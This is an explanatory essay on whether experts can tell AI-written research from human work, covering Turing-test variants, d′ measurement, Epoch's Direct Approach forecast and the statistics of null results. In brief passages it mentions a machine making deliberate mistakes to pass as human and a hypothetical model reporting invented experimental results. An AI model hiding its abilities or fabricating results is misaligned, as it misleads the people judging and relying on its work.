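# Can experts tell AI research from human research, and what does it show when they cannot?

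## What a discrimination test is

In a discrimination test, a judge tries to tell which pieces of work came from a machine and which from a person. The work can be a chat, a painting or an essay. Over the past few years researchers have also run such tests on scientific work, including abstracts, project proposals and whole papers. In two related kinds of test, nobody is asked to guess the source. In one, the judge grades the work without knowing who made it. In the other, the work goes through a real selection process, such as conference peer review.

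People run these tests to find out how good AI systems are at research. If a physicist can't tell a machine's project proposal from a colleague's, that may mean the machine can do at least part of the colleague's job. Whether it does depends largely on who the judge was, what the judge saw, and how often the same judge would mistake a human's work for a machine's.

### From conversation to research

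The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss, with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to say which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

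So the original standard compares two error rates. Many people remember a different one, because Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that the organisers of a well-known chatbot event mistook this prediction for a pass mark. The researchers also played both versions of the game, with no time limit. Interrogators picked out GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, in 36 of 37 games, but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37. The machine fell far short of Turing's original standard because it fooled interrogators much less often than the men did.

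Jones and Bergen (2025) got the opposite result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their interrogators had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine side by side. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time. The short time limit may have helped the machine, but it probably doesn't fully explain the result. In a later fifteen-minute version that Temtsin and colleagues describe, interrogators still identified GPT-5 correctly in only 41% of games. The models and the instructions differed too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports a model passing in Finland, lists the prompt and the participants' knowledge of AI among the factors that decide the outcome.

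*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, makes the old complaint that Turing never said how many judges the machine must convince, how qualified they should be, or for how long. He gave a few of these details in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, where a jury replaces the single interrogator. The jury has to judge quite a number of times, and sometimes it is really dealing with a man, so the experimenter can count how often it takes a person for a machine. The jurors could ask anything, and Turing wanted people who were not experts on machines. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he thought it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance on those terms.

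Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who built early programs that imitated specialists, later adapted Turing's game from small talk to science. He thought the game mostly tested breadth of everyday knowledge, and in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003) he proposed testing depth of reasoning instead. In his version, the human player and the judge are both members of the US National Academies and work in the same field. An astrophysicist, for example, questions a fellow astrophysicist and a computer, poses problems, asks for explanations and theories, and then decides which is the colleague. The players can stick to the field's jargon to keep everyday language out of the test. Feigenbaum would count the challenge as met if the judge failed to choose reliably in one field out of three.

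He also saw that a machine far better than any scientist would be easy to spot, because it would offer theories that no human had reached. Turing had met a smaller version of this problem in arithmetic, where a machine that answered too accurately would give itself away, and he proposed that it make mistakes on purpose. Judges still use such clues. Some of the most accurate verdicts that Jones and Bergen collected came from interrogators who noticed that one partner didn't know something any AI should know. So when a judge can tell the machine from the human, the reason may be that the machine is better.

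Most tests of research work since then have dropped the questioning that both men relied on. Turing compared his game to the viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A reviewer who has only the text of a finished proposal can't ask its author why the second experiment comes before the third.

### Three designs

In one design, the authorship test, the judge says whether an AI or a human produced a piece of work. The judge may see one item at a time or a pair, one by an AI and one by a human. Jones and Bergen think pairs make it harder for the machine to pass as human, because the judge can compare it with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is artificial. A judge who sees single items has to compare each one with their own idea of human work, and may call everything human.

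In a blind quality rating, the judge scores each item without being told who or what produced it, and is not asked to guess. The experimenter then compares the average score of the AI items with that of the human items. The human items are needed because a score of 6 out of 10 means little alone.

These two designs can easily give different results for the same work. A dull, muddled proposal would pass an authorship test if it looked just like the dull, muddled proposals people write, but it would score badly on quality. A brilliant proposal in a recognisable machine style would score well on quality and fail the authorship test. Some researchers ask both questions at once. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) does this for art, with one hypothesis about whether people can recognise AI images and another about whether they value them as highly as human ones. In *AI's Capability in Assisting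 Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), reviewers guessed who had written each physics research proposal, and human and AI reviewers also scored the proposals for quality.

An acceptance test submits AI-generated work to a real selection process to see whether it is accepted. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), by the developers of the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers, calls blind peer review a kind of Turing test. The comparison is a bit loose, because referees only have to decide whether a paper is good enough for the venue, not who or what wrote it, and venues differ enormously in what they accept. But referees are doing their actual job, and their decisions have consequences, which is true of few laboratory studies.

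### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose experts caught 70% of AI-written abstracts. That figure alone doesn't show whether they can tell AI-written abstracts from human-written ones, because an expert who answered "AI" to every abstract would catch 100%.

An authorship test needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of AI-produced items that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human-produced items that the judge calls AI. Guessing makes the two rates equal. Someone who flips a coin scores 50% on both, and someone who says "AI" nine times out of ten regardless of the item scores 90% on both. In a test with pairs, guessing gets 50% correct.

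Psychologists who study perception have a standard way to combine the two rates, known as signal detection theory. It works like this. Every item gives the judge some amount of evidence that a machine made it. AI items give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two kinds of item form two overlapping bell curves. The judge picks a cut-off and answers "AI" to everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The formula, as Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give it, is

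d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The simple formula assumes that both curves have the same width.

The hit rate alone can hide a large difference between two judges. Suppose each catches 70% of the AI items, but the first wrongly flags 10% of the human items and the second wrongly flags 60%. Since z(70%) is 0.52, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(60%) is 0.25, d′ is about 1.8 for the first judge and about 0.3 for the second. If half the items are AI, the first judge gets 80% of all items right and the second gets 55%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

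The judges also differ in response bias, the tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item. The usual measure is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where zero means no bias. The first judge has a c of about +0.4, so she favours "human" and answers "AI" only when fairly sure. The second has a c of about −0.4, an equal bias towards "AI". A judge's bias can change without any change in her ability to tell AI items from human ones. If the first judge also flagged 60% of human items but kept her d′ of 1.8, she would correctly flag about 98% of AI items.

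In practice, judges can lean towards either answer. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), people looking at social media posts tended to answer "human". The four physicists who reviewed the proposals in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* leaned slightly towards "AI". They correctly identified about 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones, giving a false-alarm rate of 28% and a d′ of about 1.4.

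Bias can also hide sensitivity. Nartker and colleagues studied people who overlook an unexpected object because they are busy with another task. Among those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 64% still correctly picked the side on which a red line had appeared, where guessing would give 50%. They had leaned toward "no" when asked a yes-or-no question. A reviewer who answers "human" because accusing a colleague feels rude may likewise be able to detect more than that answer shows. This is one reason to present papers in pairs or to ask reviewers how confident they are.

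A reviewer who is told that most of the texts are AI-written should also be readier to answer "AI". *Represented but misread* (2026) used this to test language models as judges, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge would raise the odds that each text is AI-written by the same factor. Because this shift is the same for every text, d′ should not change.

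The share of submissions that are AI-written affects how often an accusation is correct, even when d′ is fixed. Suppose 10 of 100 submissions are AI-written. The first judge flags 7 of those and 9 of the 90 human-written ones, so more than half of her accusations are false. The second judge flags the same 7 and 54 of the human-written ones.

A d′ below zero means the judge can separate the two kinds of item but has the labels the wrong way round. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate corresponds to a negative d′. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would have picked it as the human half the time, so these judges detected some difference and took it for a sign of humanity. Tiny samples cause a different problem. A judge who catches ten AI items out of ten has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in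 online interaction* (2026) uses, is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items before dividing. With ten AI and ten human items, a perfect judge then gets a d′ of about 3.4.

A d′ depends on both the judge and the texts being judged. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one written by a human and one by a model. When asked to find the AI answer, people had a d′ of 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When asked to find the human answer, they had a d′ of 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5, judging the GPT-5 pairs, had a d′ of about 2 on both tasks. An experimenter who used only human judges might have concluded that few detectable differences remained between GPT-5's answers and the human ones.

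A d′ near zero could also mean that the judges weren't trying. Jones and Bergen checked for this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators took it for the human in 23% of games, well below chance, so they could detect a weak machine. An item like this, known to be AI-made or known to be bad, is called a positive control.

### Why forecasters want such a test

Forecasting when AI will do research as well as people requires a way to measure research ability, which has no single score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists software engineering, running experiments, replicating results and coming up with ideas as things to track separately, and notes that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering. Judging which experiments are worth running is another separate ability, and *TasteVal* (2026) attempts to measure it alone, against human experts.

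An expert's verdict on a finished piece of work seems to avoid these problems. A good referee considers whether the idea is new, whether the experiments support it and whether anyone should care, then gives one answer. Feigenbaum complained that Turing's judge must combine many dimensions of intelligence into a single judgement, but that is what appeals to a forecaster. Scientists also accept such verdicts about each other, so forecasters can use them without first agreeing on what research ability is.

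Forecasting questions can also be resolved by a judge's verdict. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), survey respondents gave a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn a "weak accept" or better. Experts then graded the two papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* covers three leading machine learning conferences before 2028, and 118 forecasters together put the chance at 63%. If the answer depends on the list of authors, as the wording suggests, a conference's ban on AI authors could keep it at "no" however good the papers get. Another Metaculus question concerns the first AI-written post that the editors of the forum LessWrong select for promotion, and a post counts only if nobody had revealed its AI authorship by then. The research group Epoch AI built a forecasting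 method based on how much text a judge needs to tell a model from a human expert.

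## The argument that indistinguishable output implies competence

Epoch's method starts from the training loss, which developers already track. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are on average. Developers can predict fairly well how far the loss will fall if they train with more computing power. But nobody can look at a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 and say whether the model can now write a chemistry paper.

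In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed converting a model's loss into the amount of text an expert would have to read to tell the model's work from a human's. They then asked how much training a model would need for that amount to reach, say, the length of a scientific paper. They wanted an alternative to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, whose estimates of training requirements, based on biological comparisons, spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett called the method the Direct Approach because it works from the loss itself.

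### The premise

The method assumes that a model is competent if its papers can't be distinguished from human papers. Barnett argues for this in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a LessWrong post. He reasons that if the model's papers were worse than human papers in some way, a good enough judge could use the defect to tell them apart. So if no judge can tell them apart, the model's papers have no such defect.

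Competence doesn't imply indistinguishable output. A Go program can play superbly in a style that no human would use, and a judge would spot it quickly. If the premise is right, training a model until its papers pass for a scientist's would be enough to produce a competent scientist, but less training might also be enough. This gives forecasters an upper bound on the training needed.

Barnett also simplifies by treating science as the writing of good papers. Real research involves proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and collecting data, but he thinks that good papers, with no fraud or statistical trickery, presumably come from a process that does all of this reliably.

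### The loss as a measure of evidence

The training loss is a quantity called cross-entropy, and it has two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p‖q)

Here p is the probability that humans write each token, and q is the model's probability. H(p), the entropy, is how unpredictable human writing is, since even a perfect predictor can't know whether an author will write "big" or "large". The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from the model's errors. More training shrinks it, so it is also called reducible loss. If it reached zero, the model would write every text as often as humans do, and a judge would have no difference to detect.

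The usual unit is the nat, which comes from the natural logarithm. If a model gave the next token a probability of 50%, that token adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to its loss.

The KL divergence is also the average amount of evidence that a judge who knows both sets of probabilities gets from each token of human text. If a human would choose a certain word 4% of the time and the model 2%, seeing that word doubles the odds that a human is writing, which is 0.69 nats of evidence. Words that the model would choose more often lower those odds, but over a long human text the net evidence for a human writer grows by an average of D_KL per token.

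Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a judge who carries out a sequential probability ratio test, a procedure that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. She starts with even odds, reads one token at a time and updates the odds after each. As soon as the odds for either answer reach a level that she set in advance, she stops and gives that answer. If she wants to be 99% sure, she stops at 99 to 1. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, uses 10 to 1. The odds go up and down along the way, but each token moves their logarithm towards the truth by the reducible loss, on average. Dividing the distance by the average step gives Liu's approximation:

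tokens needed ≈ ln 10 / reducible loss

A judge facing a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token needs about 230 tokens, or one long paragraph, to reach a likelihood ratio of 10, since ln 10 is about 2.3. No other judge can reach the same confidence with fewer tokens on average, because this one uses all the evidence in the text.

The approximation leaves out cases where the judge reaches the wrong answer first. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a fuller formula in a related calculation, and that formula would lower the 230 to about 190. More seriously, the training loss measures how well the model predicts human text, but the judge may be reading machine text. She then needs the reverse quantity, which is how surprising the text would be if a human had written it, and training doesn't measure that. Liu treats the two quantities as equal when the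 model is close to human, but they could differ a lot if the model occasionally wrote something no human would.

### How much text a human judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance, relative to a particular judge, as the average amount of output the judge needs to see before reliably telling the model from a human expert. In their chess example, a grandmaster who needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster will rarely manage it within one game, because most games are much shorter. They would expect that program to play about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

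No grandmaster is an ideal judge, so they add a slowdown factor:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor) / slowdown

The Bayes factor is the amount by which the evidence should multiply the odds. With a slowdown of 50, evidence that should take a judge from even odds to 10 to 1 takes her only to about 1.05 to 1. She needs 50 times as much text, so the 230 tokens become 11,500. Barnett and Besiroglu also describe her as someone who takes in only one piece of evidence in 50 and weighs it correctly, which on average requires the same amount of text.

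The table applies Liu's formula to judges with different slowdown factors.

| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Ideal judge | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 50 | Slowdown 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 tokens | 230 | 1,150 | 6,700 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 2,300 | 11,500 | 67,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 23,000 | 115,000 | 670,000 |

Epoch estimates that an average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, the ideal judge would reach an answer early in the first page, a judge with a slowdown of 10 halfway through the paper, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 near the start of a third paper.

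"Indistinguishable" always means indistinguishable over a certain length, to a certain judge. A model whose abstracts pass as human may still fail with a full paper, because the judge gets more evidence. It may also fail with several papers, if the judge knows they come from one source and can combine the evidence. Similarly, in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020), an ideal detector's error rate on a text of fixed length falls exponentially with the number of tokens, and falls faster the larger the reducible loss. Tests of software show a similar pattern, at least for short texts. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which covers passages of 10 to 150 tokens, longer passages were easier to classify until accuracy levelled off, and factual passages needed more tokens than the others.

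Barnett and Besiroglu's forecast depends on the slowdown factor and on the k-performance at which a model becomes good enough. Their 15th to 85th percentile ranges are about 10 to 289 for the slowdown and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the required k-performance. These are guesses, made by averaging estimates from Epoch staff. In Epoch AI's later *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the staff estimates had a median slowdown of 53. The researchers called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model, because they had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell real text from machine text.

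### From text length to training compute

The last step uses a scaling law. In 2022, researchers at Google's AI lab DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. People call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built with it. Barnett and Besiroglu take E to be the entropy of human writing and the other two terms to be the KL divergence. For a developer who splits a computing budget optimally between parameters and data, Liu condenses the law to

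reducible loss ≈ 1070 / C^0.154

where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. Barnett and Besiroglu call the relationship between compute and k-performance linear, but it is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling the compute lengthens the text a judge needs by only about 11%, and it takes a hundredfold increase to double it.

Liu applied this calculation to GPT-4, assuming that OpenAI trained it with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This gives a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token, so a judge with a slowdown of 10 would need about 170 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. A typical paper of 4,000 words is about 27 times longer. Staying indistinguishable for that length would take about two billion times the compute and cost around 200 years of world GDP. Liu concluded that the first artificial scientist would almost certainly not be just a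 scaled-up GPT.

Barnett was more optimistic. His central estimate was that, with 2022 algorithms, it would take 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP to reach transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought 10^40 was a reasonable hard upper bound. Epoch's interactive model combines the compute requirement with projections of investment and of progress in hardware and algorithms, and gives a median arrival date of 2029.

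That date depends heavily on the guesses. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* experimented with a version whose median was 2033. Assuming that human judges were only two to five times slower than ideal moved the median to 2076, because a model has to match human writing more closely to pass sharper judges. Raising the required k-performance tenfold moved it to 2057.

The scaling law is uncertain too. In 2024, Epoch researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the original formula didn't fit it. Their own fit raised E by 0.13 nats, from 1.69 to 1.82, which is almost as much as the 0.14 nats of reducible loss that Liu calculated for GPT-4. Their other new values lower that reducible loss to about 0.08 nats, which nearly doubles the text a judge needs. The standard error on E alone is 0.03 nats, three times the reducible loss in the 230-token example.

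One of Barnett's commenters questioned whether E is the entropy of human writing or only the limit for this kind of model, trained in this way on this data. Barnett replied that the two should be equal if the models are flexible enough, but admitted that real models probably wouldn't reach the entropy of human writing, for example because they can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Liu compared E with older estimates of the entropy of English, based on guessing games and file compression. Most of these are around 0.8 bits per character, while E is 0.54. He suspects that much of the difference comes from how the software splits text into tokens.

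### Slow judges and mistaken judges

Liu also roughly estimated the slowdown factor using *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right in 60% to 70% of games. By his count, each side wrote about 30 to 50 tokens, so he estimated that players extracted 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge should get 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, which makes the slowdown factor 5 to 14.

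This is a very weak basis for a number. The game used several different bots, and Liu had a compute figure only for GPT-4, which was an estimate because the developer hadn't published the real one. The Chinchilla law describes how well a model predicts internet text, while the game tested how well bots could pass as human in conversation. The players were also members of the public, who may be much worse or much better at spotting a bot than a chemist is at spotting a fake chemistry paper.

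The result also suggests that "slowdown" is the wrong description. A judge who was merely slow would lean towards the same answer as an ideal judge, but with less confidence. If she had to guess when the two minutes ran out, she would be right as often as the ideal judge. On Liu's figures, an ideal judge would have been right nearly every time, but the players were wrong in 30% to 40% of games, so they must have missed or misread some of the evidence.

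In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) liked the approach overall and recommended publication, but the slowdown factor irritated him. He argued that if people updated too slowly by a constant factor, they could notice this and correct for it. A judge who overlooks 49 pieces of evidence out of 50 can't do that, so Barnett and Besiroglu's two descriptions differ more than they suggest. Sempere guessed that people also update in the wrong direction, taking a sign of a machine for a sign of a human. The interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human seem to have done this. A slowdown factor can't describe this error, because dividing the weight of evidence by 50 doesn't change which answer it supports. A judge who keeps making this mistake will grow more confident in the wrong answer as she reads more text.

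Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a proper measurement of the slowdown in their Appendix B. Volunteers would read a text by a human or a model, pressing a key to reveal each word, and stop when they were 90% confident of the source. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. The experimenters would then compare the number of words the volunteers read with the number an ideal judge would need. They could repeat this with different sources of text to test the prediction that the slowdown is constant.

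Liu points out that the ideal judge's number is hard to calculate because it requires the probability that a human would write a given sequence of words. A phrase like "technically fork" may never occur in any collection of human text, even though somebody could write it. He suggests using two language models as the two sources, so that the experimenter knows both sets of probabilities. Volunteers would pay a little play money for each new character and then bet on which model was writing. This would give a clear measure of how well they can tell one model from another, but the result might not carry over to a physicist reading a research proposal, who relies on knowing physics.

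Nobody appears to have published a run of the Appendix B experiment. Gundlach and colleagues reused the slowdown factor in 2025 with assumed values.

Zhao and colleagues' results allow a crude estimate of the slowdown if GPT-5 stands in for the ideal judge. Since d′ grows with the square root of the amount of evidence, people would have needed about 7 times as many answers as GPT-5 to find the AI answer equally well (a d′ of 0.77 against 2), and about 55 times as many to find the human one (0.27 against 2). The true factors must be higher, because GPT-5 isn't an ideal judge either. Both figures are roughly in line with Epoch's guesses, but a constant slowdown looks doubtful because they differ so much for the same people reading the same kind of text.

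### Can incompetent work pass?

The premise could fail if a model's output were indistinguishable from a scientist's but scientifically poor. This might happen if the model's errors were rare but glaring. Sempere mentions image models that usually get everything right but sometimes draw a malformed hand. Suppose a model writes like a good scientist but makes an absurd blunder once every 50,000 tokens, on average. A judge would need about 50,000 tokens to catch one, which is well within the range that Epoch's staff thought might be transformative. About one paper in ten would contain a blunder. Whether anyone could employ such a model as a scientist depends on how much damage the blunders do, which k-performance doesn't measure.

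A model's average error can also be small because its errors are confined to the few tokens that matter most. Suppose a paper has 5,600 tokens, 20 of which state the discovery. The model matches a good scientist everywhere else, but each of those 20 tokens gives 1 nat of evidence that a model wrote the paper. The average over the paper is below 0.004 nats per token. An ideal judge would still identify the model easily, because 20 nats amount to odds of several hundred million to one. But a judge who takes in only one token in 50 has about a two-in-three chance of missing all 20.

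This matters because Barnett's argument for the premise is about a judge who can exploit any defect, while his forecast is about a judge who overlooks most of them. If an ideal judge can't tell AI papers from human ones, the AI papers can't contain many wrong discoveries where the human papers contain right ones. The same conclusion follows for a human judge only if she is much better at noticing bad science than at noticing odd word choices. Experts probably are, which is a good reason to use them as judges, but the method applies the same slowdown factor to every kind of defect.

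Gundlach and colleagues argue that a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the small set of tokens that deal with elementary arithmetic, so a tiny improvement in average loss may come with a large gain in ability. One of Barnett's commenters made the reverse point, that a model could keep reducing its average loss by getting better at text unrelated to science.

Even an ideal judge who sees only text could fail to tell invented results from real ones. Suppose that, given everything published so far, an experiment is equally likely to come out positive or negative. A model that never runs such experiments could report a positive result half the time and a negative one half the time, in flawless scientific prose. Over many experiments, its papers would contain the same mixture of results as the papers of scientists who did the work. The KL divergence between the two distributions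 of papers would be zero, but half the model's results would be wrong.

Another commenter argued that most science requires looking at the world, which is why scientists spend so much on equipment. Barnett agreed that science takes a lot more than thinking well, and said he mainly wanted to predict when models could reason reliably over long stretches of text. His reply is sensible, but it means that passing the test would show only that a model can reason like a scientist on paper. Somebody would still have to check that it can find things out.

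### Novelty

Barnett and Besiroglu also treat language as a stationary ergodic process. Roughly, this means that the statistics of a text are the same wherever one starts reading, and that one could learn all of them from a single long enough sample. They know that real language isn't like this, but they need the assumption to apply Wald's test to text, where each word depends on the words before it.

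Sempere wondered whether texts that contain new scientific discoveries could fit the assumption, though he hadn't thought about it much and didn't expect it to introduce a large error. One of Barnett's commenters argued more bluntly that important new papers go beyond all previous papers, so a model that matches the previous ones may only be able to rehash what people already know. Barnett called this a good point, but answered that GPT-3.5 was already writing poems that went beyond its training text, so models seem to learn how to do what writers do rather than just copy the results. Poems are weak evidence for this, since a new poem doesn't have to be true. A third commenter wanted a different test, in which a model gets only the information that Newton had before he found his laws of motion and has to come up with equivalent laws.

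A paper's length may also be a poor guide to how difficult its research was. An equation that describes some part of nature can be very short, as another commenter observed, but finding it may require keeping many things in mind. If so, a model could write 5,600 coherent tokens and still be unable to do the thinking that a paper of that length can require.

### Competent work that is easy to spot

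There are also objections that the test is too strict. The KL divergence counts every difference between the model and a human author, including those that no reader would care about. Suppose that human authors write "we show" half the time and "we find" the other half, and that a model always writes "we show". Each "we show" doubles the odds that the author is a machine, so four of them move even odds to 16 to 1. An ideal judge could then be fairly confident that a machine wrote the paper without having learnt anything about the quality of the research.

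The Chinchilla law applies to models that learn by predicting text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct answer or a working program, and they train models on text that other models wrote. Gundlach and colleagues say that these methods change what models learn, and they are unsure whether their argument from the loss still holds for such models. A model trained this way could become more competent at research while its writing became less like a human's, which would lower its k-performance.

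An experimenter could still measure such a model's k-performance by giving its papers to a judge, but the Chinchilla law can no longer predict the result from the training budget. Systems such as the AI Scientist now write whole papers and cost nowhere near 200 years of world GDP to build, which fits Liu's conclusion that plain scaling wouldn't be the way to reach this ability.

Barnett and Besiroglu can accept these objections, because they claim only an upper bound on the compute required. If a competent model takes less compute to train than an indistinguishable one, the bound is loose but still correct. Epoch calls it a "soft" upper bound, and lowered its estimates of the compute requirement because someone might find a more efficient method. The problems with rare blunders, misplaced errors and experiments nobody ran are more serious. If they are real, a model could reach the required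 k-performance and still be a bad scientist, and the bound would be too low.

### Later revisions

Barnett wrote in his post that the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI, but he thought the existing models were probably worse.

Epoch revised the interactive version several times. In July 2023 it made the downward adjustment to the compute requirement, in October it updated the growth rates for investment and algorithms, and in January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive this century. Its list of changes ends in March 2024, when it switched off the interactive controls. The list doesn't include a new estimate of the slowdown factor or the corrected scaling law, which Convergence Analysis reported that Epoch meant to add. When Convergence Analysis tried the corrected values in an earlier version of Epoch's code, the median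 date moved from 2054 to 2044.

Later work on the same question mostly does not use a judge. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, uses computing power to estimate the share of work tasks that AI can do, an approach that Epoch credits to Cotra and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict benchmark scores from the training budget without using the loss as an intermediate step. They also call this a direct approach, but it is unrelated to Epoch's. Their method works only for abilities that have a benchmark.

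Besiroglu has since left Epoch to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* gives his timelines as 2045 or later, at least 16 years after the median date in the interactive model. Epoch had always warned that the model's output didn't represent its authors' overall views.

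## What follows when a judge cannot tell

Barnett's premise is about defects that no judge could find. A real study shows the much weaker result that a few judges read a few papers and didn't tell the AI's from the humans'. How much this counts in the AI's favour depends mostly on how easily those judges would have passed an AI that can't do research.

### Weighing a pass

Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

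posterior odds of capability = prior odds × P(not told apart | capable) / P(not told apart | not capable)

Suppose a capable system passes 90% of the time, and a weak one passes 60% of the time because the judges skim. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is capable by only 1.5, which raises a 20% probability to 27%. If careful judges would still pass the capable system 90% of the time but the weak one only 5%, a pass multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the same 20% to 82%.

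A pass multiplies the odds that a system is capable by the pass rate of capable systems divided by that of weak ones. The first rate can't exceed 1, so a pass is strong evidence only if weak systems rarely pass. If weak systems pass 60% of the time, a pass can multiply the odds by at most 1.67, even if capable systems always pass.

The table applies the rule to four imaginary judges.

| What the judge does | Capable system passes | Weak system passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail multiplies the odds by |
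|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Checks the science carefully | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.11 |
| Looks only at style | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Looks at style and science | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 0.95 |

A verdict based only on style carries no information about the quality of the research. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, notes that a machine's answers can be perfectly sensible and still reveal that it is a machine because they are stilted. Asking the judges for their reasons helps, as does using a blind quality rating instead, though a rater who dislikes the style may still mark the paper down.

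A judge who looks at both style and science catches nearly every AI paper. It would therefore be impressive for one to pass as human, but a fail would hardly change the odds.

### "Not significantly above chance"

The calculation assumes that the judges couldn't tell. Experimenters may base this on a significance test, which checks whether the judges did better than guessing would explain. In 20 independent judgements, a guesser gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time and 15 or more about 2% of the time, so a judge needs at least 15 right to beat chance at the 5% level.

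A judge who is truly right 70% of the time scores at least 15 out of 20 in only 42% of such tests, a figure called the test's power. In the other 58%, the experimenter finds nothing significant, even though the judge has a d′ of about 1 if she is unbiased. She could get 14 out of 20, which is exactly 70%, and still count as "not significantly above chance". The four physicists who reviewed research proposals were right about 75% of the time, and a test of this size would fail to detect that ability 38% of the time. An experimenter needs about 40 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a judge who is right 70% of the time.

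This mistake is also common outside AI. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, says researchers often wrongly conclude from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, point out that such a result can arise either because there is no meaningful difference or because the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one.

An equivalence test can show that judges perform close to chance. Drug researchers use these tests to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one. No experiment can show that judges perform exactly at chance, though, because statistics can't support the hypothesis that a true effect is exactly zero, as *Introduction to Equivalence Testing with TOSTER* explains.

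The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The experimenter chooses a margin, for example 40% to 60% correct, then tests whether the data rule out an accuracy of 60% or more and whether they rule out 40% or less. If the data rule out both, the judges are close enough to guessing for the purpose at hand. The lower limit is needed because judges can have a negative d′, like the interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human.

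Twenty judgements are far too few for this. A judge who is right 60% of the time in the long run will get 10 or fewer out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so even a score of exactly half doesn't rule out that level of ability. With this margin, a judge who scores exactly half needs about 75 judgements to pass the equivalence test. A judge who is only guessing won't always score exactly half, so she needs more than 200 to have an 80% chance of passing. Narrowing the margin to 45% to 55% roughly quadruples these numbers.

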